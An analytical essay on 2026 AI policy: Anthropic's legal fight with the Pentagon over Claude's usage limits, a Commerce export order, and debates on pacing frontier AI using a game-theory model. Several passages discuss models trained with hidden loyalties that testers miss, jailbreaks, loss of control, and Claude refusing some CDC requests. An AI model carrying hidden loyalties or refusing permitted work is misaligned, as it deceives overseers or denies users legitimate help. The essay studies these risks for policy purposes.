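Amodei had a different reason for each refusal. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, a technical objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of spying on Americans that lawmakers never considered when they wrote the existing laws, an argument that gets stronger as models improve. The same worry had led him, in his January essay, to list uses of AI that democracies should forbid themselves.

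The two limits were weaker than the dispute over them suggests. Lin found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its policy there. If officials had used Claude to sort through Americans' messages, the company would probably have found out only from a leak.

The Pentagon had two complaints about how the limits worked in practice. The first was that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version. Anthropic then helped fix the problem. The second concerned a military operation, which was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative site. An Anthropic executive had asked a software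 supplier about Claude's part in the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, also said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. His account is the most damaging part of the record for Anthropic. The company meant exceptions as a concession, but the military would have had to ask a supplier for one during an operation.

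### An ultimatum and a blacklist

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require companies to fill orders for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

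This threat comes closer to compulsion, the third route to control, than anything else American officials have said to an AI company in public. It was also hard to reconcile with the other threat, because Hegseth would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security to use the Act and as a danger to use the label. He never invoked the Act, so nobody found out whether a president can use it to make a company retrain a model that refuses some requests, which would have been much harder than removing a sentence from a contract.

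Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though he had no legal power to order this.

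Agencies obeyed at once, including some with no national security role, such as the housing finance regulator. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a message to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

Hegseth signed the formal decisions afterward, on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Michael dated the day before. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". In April Anthropic offered the government its new model Mythos, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it.

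Lin thought that nobody who feared sabotage by Anthropic would have behaved this way, and that seems right. Officials don't usually hurry to sign a contract with a company they believe may disable their weapons. Their conduct fits much better with wanting to force a supplier to accept their terms and to warn other suppliers against refusing.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In his memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The company cannot do either, because it hands over a finished model that runs on the government's machines, where Anthropic has no access to it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. The government offered no evidence against this account. By the time of the rulings it had dropped the memo's claim, according to Herbert Smith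 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Pentagon retreated to a narrower worry, that Anthropic could train a later model to behave in ways the testers would miss. This is a serious possibility and resembles the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues had warned about. Testers can easily detect that a model refuses to write about biological weapons, but they may not detect one that behaves normally until a rare situation arises.

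However, the worry applies to every supplier. Lin wrote that Claude was no riskier than "any other 'black box'" model, and the government identified nothing in Anthropic's technology that set it apart from its competitors'. Replacing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's and Google's leaves the Pentagon with the same problem, except that it trusts those companies more. Outside audits of all military models would address the danger better than a ban on the one company that had announced its limits in advance.

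### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It sued in San Francisco over section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers might tamper with military computer systems. The second law, section 4713, is part of a procurement law from 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under that section, so Anthropic challenged that one there.

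In the early rulings, Lin suspended the presidential ban, Hegseth's order and the label under section 3252 on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The United States was then fighting Iran, and the Pentagon used Claude in that war after the talks had collapsed.

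The final rulings came four weeks apart, and the wording of the two laws explains much of the difference.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
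| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: the label is unlawful | September 25: the exclusion is lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin reasoned that an adversary who subverts a system works in secret, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about the terms of a contract, and that a supplier doesn't become an enemy of the United States by asking questions or being stubborn. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he only asserted that none was available.

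In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that a person can manipulate something without meaning harm, so he did not need to find an enemy. He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and RedState quotes him as accepting that the company did so "with noble intentions". In his view, section 4713 turned on the effect on the product, whatever the motive. He accepted that Lin could reasonably have found no bad motive under the other law, so the two rulings do not contradict each other on this point.

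Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", must mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor whose terms the secretary dislikes must give in or risk being officially designated a security threat.

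Her reading seems the better one, because the majority's reading covers almost everything. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could apply to a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or to any developer able to send out an update. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" when it could have written "adversary" again, but that explains only why an American company can fall under the law, not why ordinary product design should count as manipulation.

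The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic turned to the press in an "increasingly hostile manner", and Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not say yes or no. Katsas found that the contract was the cause, because the Pentagon had put up with years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

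Both findings may be partly right, since the judges examined different acts. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's own lawyers admitted had no legal basis. Neither was necessary to protect military software, so punishment is the most likely motive. Katsas reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. A disagreement over terms would have been reason enough for that, even if Amodei had never given an interview.

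The practical result favored the Pentagon, which can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and annuls the orders of eight civilian agencies. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its work to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November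 18. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battle management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two refusals in the court record. RedState, which supported the Pentagon, had reported in September that Anthropic did allow weapons development.

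### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president, and Congress funds the armed forces and can restrict what they do, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier may decide which lawful operations its product will support, its chief executive gains a share in decisions about war. The next war might involve five such suppliers, each with its own rules. This argument does not depend on trusting Trump or Hegseth, and it should be especially convincing to people who fear that the head of an AI company could become too powerful. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, when he preferred a government under a constitution to a company under its founder.

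Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their tools will work, and they can't plan around a model that may judge the operation for itself. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage" an incoming threat. He weighed this against Anthropic's fear that an unrestricted model would pick the wrong targets, and he found both prospects "deeply sobering". He thought the Constitution leaves the choice between these risks to the president and the secretary of war.

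Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a moderate case for the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He agreed with Lin that officials can't end a court's review just by saying "national security", and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product. His was the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, against 15 for Anthropic from groups as different as civil libertarians, retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. That count is weak evidence about the law, but it does show how widely people worried about what officials had done.

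If accepted, the argument justifies buying from another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument does not require the government to bar the housing regulator from using Anthropic's products, or to forbid a maker of aircraft parts to use Claude in its payroll department.

A harder problem is who decides what is lawful. The executive's own lawyers decide first, often in secret, and the public may wait years to learn what they decided. The bulk collection of phone records was "lawful" in this sense until a court ruled otherwise, two years after Snowden made it public. AI surveillance could also be legal even if most voters would reject it. Amodei's example was recording and analyzing every conversation in public places. A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore does little to protect citizens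 if lawmakers have not caught up with the technology.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined a brief on Anthropic's side but also argued that people's rights should not depend on a company's choices. Later events supported that argument. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for mass surveillance, but the Pentagon had other models within months, and it had made permission for all lawful uses a standard contract term. Anthropic could also change its mind under a new chief executive, or under pressure from shareholders now that it is a public company.

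Despite their positions in the lawsuit, neither the EFF nor the government wants a supplier to set the limits. If elected officials should decide, Congress can ban the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, and the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Until then, a company's refusal is a poor safeguard, but it may delay a program or make officials explain it in public.

The September ruling weakens even that safeguard. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had plenty of other customers, and its value rose above $900 billion after the exclusion. A smaller company that depends on military contracts would probably accept the Pentagon's terms without objecting. Officials who want an AI model without restrictions may not need the Defense Production Act if suppliers know that setting a limit could get them blacklisted.

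### The order of June 12

On June 12, three and a half months after Trump's ban on Anthropic, the Commerce Department used different powers to bar the company from letting any foreign national use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The department did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said officials were concerned about jailbreaks, which are ways to trick the models past their safeguards. The company considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

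The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not tell a customer's citizenship from their location, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Just Security thought the department had most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, officials can privately tell a company that it needs a license for anything that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. They have often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, and no earlier letter had covered every foreigner. Until then, the administration had also boasted of leaving AI models alone.

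The order was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American can trick a model as easily as a foreigner can. If the safeguards were dangerously weak, the department had reason to stop everyone from using the models until Anthropic repaired them, and if they were not, there was little apparent reason to cut off a French bank. Officials probably chose export law because it was quick and already available. Just Security noted that without broader AI safety rules, the department might be able to act only through private orders to individual companies.

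When the crisis passed, it was still legally unclear whether remote use of a model counts as an export. It was also unclear whether a general weakness in a model's safeguards is closely enough connected to weapons of mass destruction to fall under this power. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon might qualify, but the argument would be much harder to make for one that helped an ordinary hacker.

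Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic again, since it had not acted against any other American developer. The dispute with the Pentagon makes the suspicion understandable, but the evidence is thin. Officials had been working with Anthropic on Mythos for two months, and that model's skill at hacking gave them a reason to single it out. Because they kept the order secret, outsiders could not tell whether it was a safety measure or revenge.

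The department later eased the restrictions, and Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. Until then, users had lost access to two of the world's best models because of a single letter, sent without a vote, a hearing or a published reason.

The order only let the government withhold the models, but Lin's findings about the Pentagon's systems suggest how a government could come closer to control. Anthropic cannot shut down a model that already runs on the military's own machines, so a government could cut off everyone else and keep using its own copy, without stealing anything or taking over a company. Nobody has shown that American officials planned this. But a license requirement could, for a while, produce the single holder of advanced AI that Musk feared in 2016.

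### What other countries did

Foreign governments learned from the order that an American official could end their access overnight. Macron's warning at the G7 summit that month shows that an ally had noticed the risk. To know whether the order changed what allies did, one would need cases in which a government or company canceled an American contract, or paid for its own model, because of those 19 days.

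The popularity of Chinese open models does not provide such cases. Low prices explain much of their share of OpenRouter traffic. Kimi K3 also appeared about two weeks after Fable came back, so businesses that turned to open models later in the summer may simply have wanted a good model they could run themselves. Some governments continued to depend on American companies despite the order, as Abu Dhabi did for its planned data center.

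The order did strengthen the case for open weights that Zuckerberg had made in 2024, when he was mainly thinking of China. An ally that fears an American cutoff can protect itself by downloading a model and keeping enough chips to run it. Since Beijing published its draft export rules in October, allies have had to consider a Chinese cutoff too. The chips are harder to get than the model, since most of the best chips come from American companies and need American licenses.

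## September to December 2026: whether fear of China rules out slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for slowing AI down. He asked the leading companies to improve their models more slowly and Washington to keep China behind. American control of the best chips, on which allies depend, was also central to this plan. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who had been at odds since OpenAI's early years, all supported him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the idea within two days.

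### A slower pace and a kept lead

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could report incidents and examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

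He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. If they slowed more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei therefore also repeated his July calls for chip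 controls and action against distillation, and asked Washington to close off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers abroad.

The two requests are compatible, because the size of the lead limits how much time slowing down can gain. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. In those 18 months the Americans have done nine months' worth of work, so they have gained nine months. The time gained before a rival catches up always equals the lead, however much the leader slows down. If the lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimated in November, democracies acting alone could gain at most a year, which is the low end of what he wanted. To gain more, they would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

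This calculation assumes that Chinese companies advance at the same speed whatever the Americans do. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, argues that slower American labs would probably slow their followers too. If Chinese companies dropped to 80% of their usual speed in the example, they would need 30 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 15. Zhipu and Moonshot had trouble when American labs blocked distillation, which suggests that followers depend on the leaders to some extent. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Scott Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, adds that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. A safety rule that took a few percent of American labs' compute would hardly affect a lead of that size.

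With China itself, Amodei would begin with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Any government could want one, since an epidemic would also threaten its own people. He hoped that Washington and Beijing would later "put a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", but he expected this to be very difficult because of AI's military value. *Silly* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes both suggestions and says that relying on a promise nobody can check is national suicide. The blogger points out that other countries could detect a nuclear test even in the 1950s, but AI developers work behind firewalls.

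People who support a slowdown accept that this problem is real. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let both governments slow down without trusting each other, as similar tools did for nuclear weapons. Until the tools exist, a government that agrees to slow down has to rely on its spies to find out whether the other side is doing the same.

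### Washington and Beijing reply

The American government had given its main objection before Amodei published. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Trump made a similar argument on September 13, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that the government could put up guardrails, but he blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces" and thought that winning would help with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

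Winning the race with China would reduce the risks only if the winner could control the AI it had built. Amodei doubted that it could, but Trump did not share this doubt. He told a conference by telephone that robots would not take over the world, and he called the companies' concerns a hoax.

Not all of his officials agreed with him. The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called Amodei's safeguards "pretty sensible" and thought they could be a model for the industry. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Sacks wrote that if Anthropic's unreleased models were so frightening, the company could slow down without anyone's permission. That is a reasonable reply to a company that wants time to test its own models,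 but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that a company that slows down alone will lose customers to its competitors.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making. Its editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

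The newspaper also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on the pace of AI development while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarizes both interviews.

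Xiang described the plan correctly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated Amodei's last step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He was therefore asking Beijing to accept second place as the starting point for talks, though that doesn't make his fear of losing control insincere. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, also criticized Amodei's approach in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thought Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". He would have started from what both sides stood to lose, as in the nuclear arms talks Amodei had mentioned.

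The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. Party officials use "ideological security" largely to mean the party's hold on power, so Amodei's hope of using AI to weaken autocracies from within is close to what Chen feared.

Altman tried to flatter Trump and Xi, telling Fortune that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The two were due to meet on September 24, but *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) found neither leader interested. Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a limit on how fast AI is developed.

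### What a lead consists of

Amodei, Bessent and Trump all assumed that the country with the best AI would gain decisive power over the others. Bauschard calls this "an incomplete link chain", a debating term for an argument with steps missing. He lists a dozen areas where a country can lead, including scores on model tests, hacking, defense against hacking, robotics, factories, energy and the use of AI in institutions. One country might not lead in all of them. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

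He suggests looking for a difference in ability that changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could attack American weapons with software that American systems could not detect, stop or recover from. The attack would also have to work outside the laboratory and on a large scale, and the advantage would have to last beyond the next model's release. Ranking first among chatbots does not by itself give a country this kind of advantage.

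Bauschard also says the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but treats China's AI as an obedient weapon. This is not quite fair, since Amodei considered both that China might lose control of its AI and that it might stay in control. But he did not explain how likely each was, or why American companies would do better. Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control, and points out that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behavior by its own models.

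Bauschard's most important point is that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. The more convinced a losing state is that AI will decide who rules the world, the more reason it has to act early. Amodei's plan could therefore increase the danger of war even if it reduced the danger of an accident.

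A lead may still be valuable, and Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he argues that it's uncertain how much there is to gain from winning the race, and that this largely determines whether a slowdown is dangerous.

### When a pause invites a sprint

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out this dependence with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The authors come mainly from the Belgian university KU Leuven and from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states compete to build it. One is ahead, and each chooses either to pause or to race. Four parameters describe the situation:

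- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead, counting compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. It can be greater than 1, which means that disaster is worse than winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a given gap guarantees victory.

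Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses builds its AI with no risk of disaster, while a state that races and wins has a 15% risk, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. They sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Subversion the leader pauses and the state behind it races. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, because each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.

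If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^(0.15/σ). A state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C],

where s is the probability that its own AI is safe and t the probability that its rival's is. Both are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

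With Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and W = 1 (the winner takes everything), the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause or both race. If it pauses while the other state races, its chance falls to 62%. The payoffs below follow from the paper's formulas, listing the leader's payoff first.

| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
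| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.57, 0.26 | 0.51, 0.21 | 0.40, 0.09 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.24, −0.55 |
| Both race | 0.60, −0.05 | 0.45, −0.20 | 0.15, −0.50 |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

At C = 1, the laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does, and the leader does better by racing too. This is the situation Bessent described. At C = 4, if the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.12 by pausing and only 0.09 by sprinting past, so it pauses too.

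The middle column shows the case that worries opponents of a slowdown. The leader still prefers to pause, because 0.51 is more than 0.45, but its pause leads the laggard to sprint. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the chance of a disaster in which everyone loses control falls from 15% to less than 6%, because only one state is racing and it will probably lose.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad defeat would be, and this is the model's weakest point. In the model, a safe loss is never worth less than 0, so a disaster is always worse than living under the winner. Somebody who fears permanent dictatorship may disagree. If defeat counts as −1, as bad as victory is good, the leader races at C = 2 under the same formulas, and pauses against a sprinting rival only when C is above about 3.7. So a strong enough fear of dictatorship justifies racing in this model,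 but only for people who don't think losing control of AI would be several times worse than winning would be good.

Bauschard's doubts have the opposite effect, because W is smaller if a lead in AI brings less than domination. Suppose the loser keeps 40% of what the winner gets, so that W = 0.6. At C = 2, the laggard then gets 0.47 by pausing and 0.46 by racing, so the mutual pause becomes stable. A credible offer to share AI's benefits would also lower W.

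In the model, an American lead can make a mutual pause harder to agree on, whereas Anthropic argued in May 2026 that talks with China about safety were more likely to succeed if the United States kept its advantage. In the example, China would not join a pause at C = 2 because pausing would leave it with a 12% chance of winning. If the two states were level, each would get 0.50 from a mutual pause and only 0.45 from breaking it, so the agreement could hold if each trusted the other. A large lead does protect a leader that pauses. At Δ = 0.5, a laggard that sprints while the leader pauses has only a 3% chance of winning.

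Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reach a similar conclusion without the formulas. They expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it in second place permanently, so they want the United States to threaten throttling and offer to forgo it if both sides slow down. Such a threat can work in the model if throttling would hold back China's AI. If the leader could widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 as a punishment, the laggard's payoff from sprinting at C = 2 would drop from 0.21 to 0.10, and it would do better to pause. But a punishment gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would prevent the punishment. Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls in place whether or not China cooperated, which protects the lead but means the United States can't offer to lift them in exchange for a slowdown.

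Roussel and colleagues list other things they left out of their model, including more than two competitors, a contest that lasts for years, and politics inside each country. They also use "pause" in an unusual sense, because one state still wins when both pause. Such a pause is closer to Amodei's careful development than to the ban the Future of Life Institute wants.

They believe that mutual restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger. Their evidence includes polls, open letters by researchers, and two events from 2023: President Biden's executive order and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. But the outcome of the game depends on what the two governments believe. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a president who is sure that AI won't take over will race even if most of his voters disagree.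 In September 2026 neither government was acting as if C were high.

### Who could stop or inspect a lab

A slowdown also needs somebody with the power to enforce it, and many people fear that power as much as they fear China. Kumari reported that Altman was worried about both humans losing control of AI and concentrated power. Measures to keep AI under control can concentrate power further. If a few companies agree on how fast to advance and shut out anyone who won't join, they may be safer, but outsiders will have less chance of catching up.

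Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but didn't want Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to set the pace. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. A company in that position has an interest in rules that keep competitors in their current order, even if its worries are genuine.

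On September 14 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. To anyone who had watched his dispute with Anthropic that spring, this was close to the government control of AI that people feared. A check that depends on the president's intelligence does not restrain the president, and employees afraid of prosecution are less likely to report misuse.

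Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. Amodei wrote that the steps advocated in the Accord were similar to his embedded evaluators. But a company that hires its own auditor can also replace it.

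On November 30 both leading labs made new proposals. Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still thought stopping altogether was neither possible nor desirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

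These steps use up very little of the American lead. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. A delay that short can't give a dictatorship the lead in AI, but it is also far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities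 for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using it would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks but no better at predicting text. If two American companies that want an agreement can't settle on a measure, negotiators from Washington and Beijing will find it harder.

By December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would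 place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, whereas in September Amodei had feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Government evaluators could find things that no outsider can see now, such as a chief executive training a secret loyalty into a model or a lab hiding a dangerous result from the public. Unlike a hired auditor, they would not depend on the company for their pay. But they would work for the department that took two of the world's best models offline in June with an unpublished letter, and a president could use what they learned to threaten a lab or copy its methods. Giving more people access would also give foreign spies more people to recruit.

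The law could reduce these dangers by separating the power to inspect models from the power to block them. Evaluators could report to Congress as well as to the president, and the law could require a regulator that blocks a model to publish its reasons and defend them in court. A statute could impose these rules, but the Accord can't because it binds nobody. A statute would also protect a lab from an official acting alone. Amodei had asked for that kind of process in June, when his own company was the target.

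### A request from the NSA

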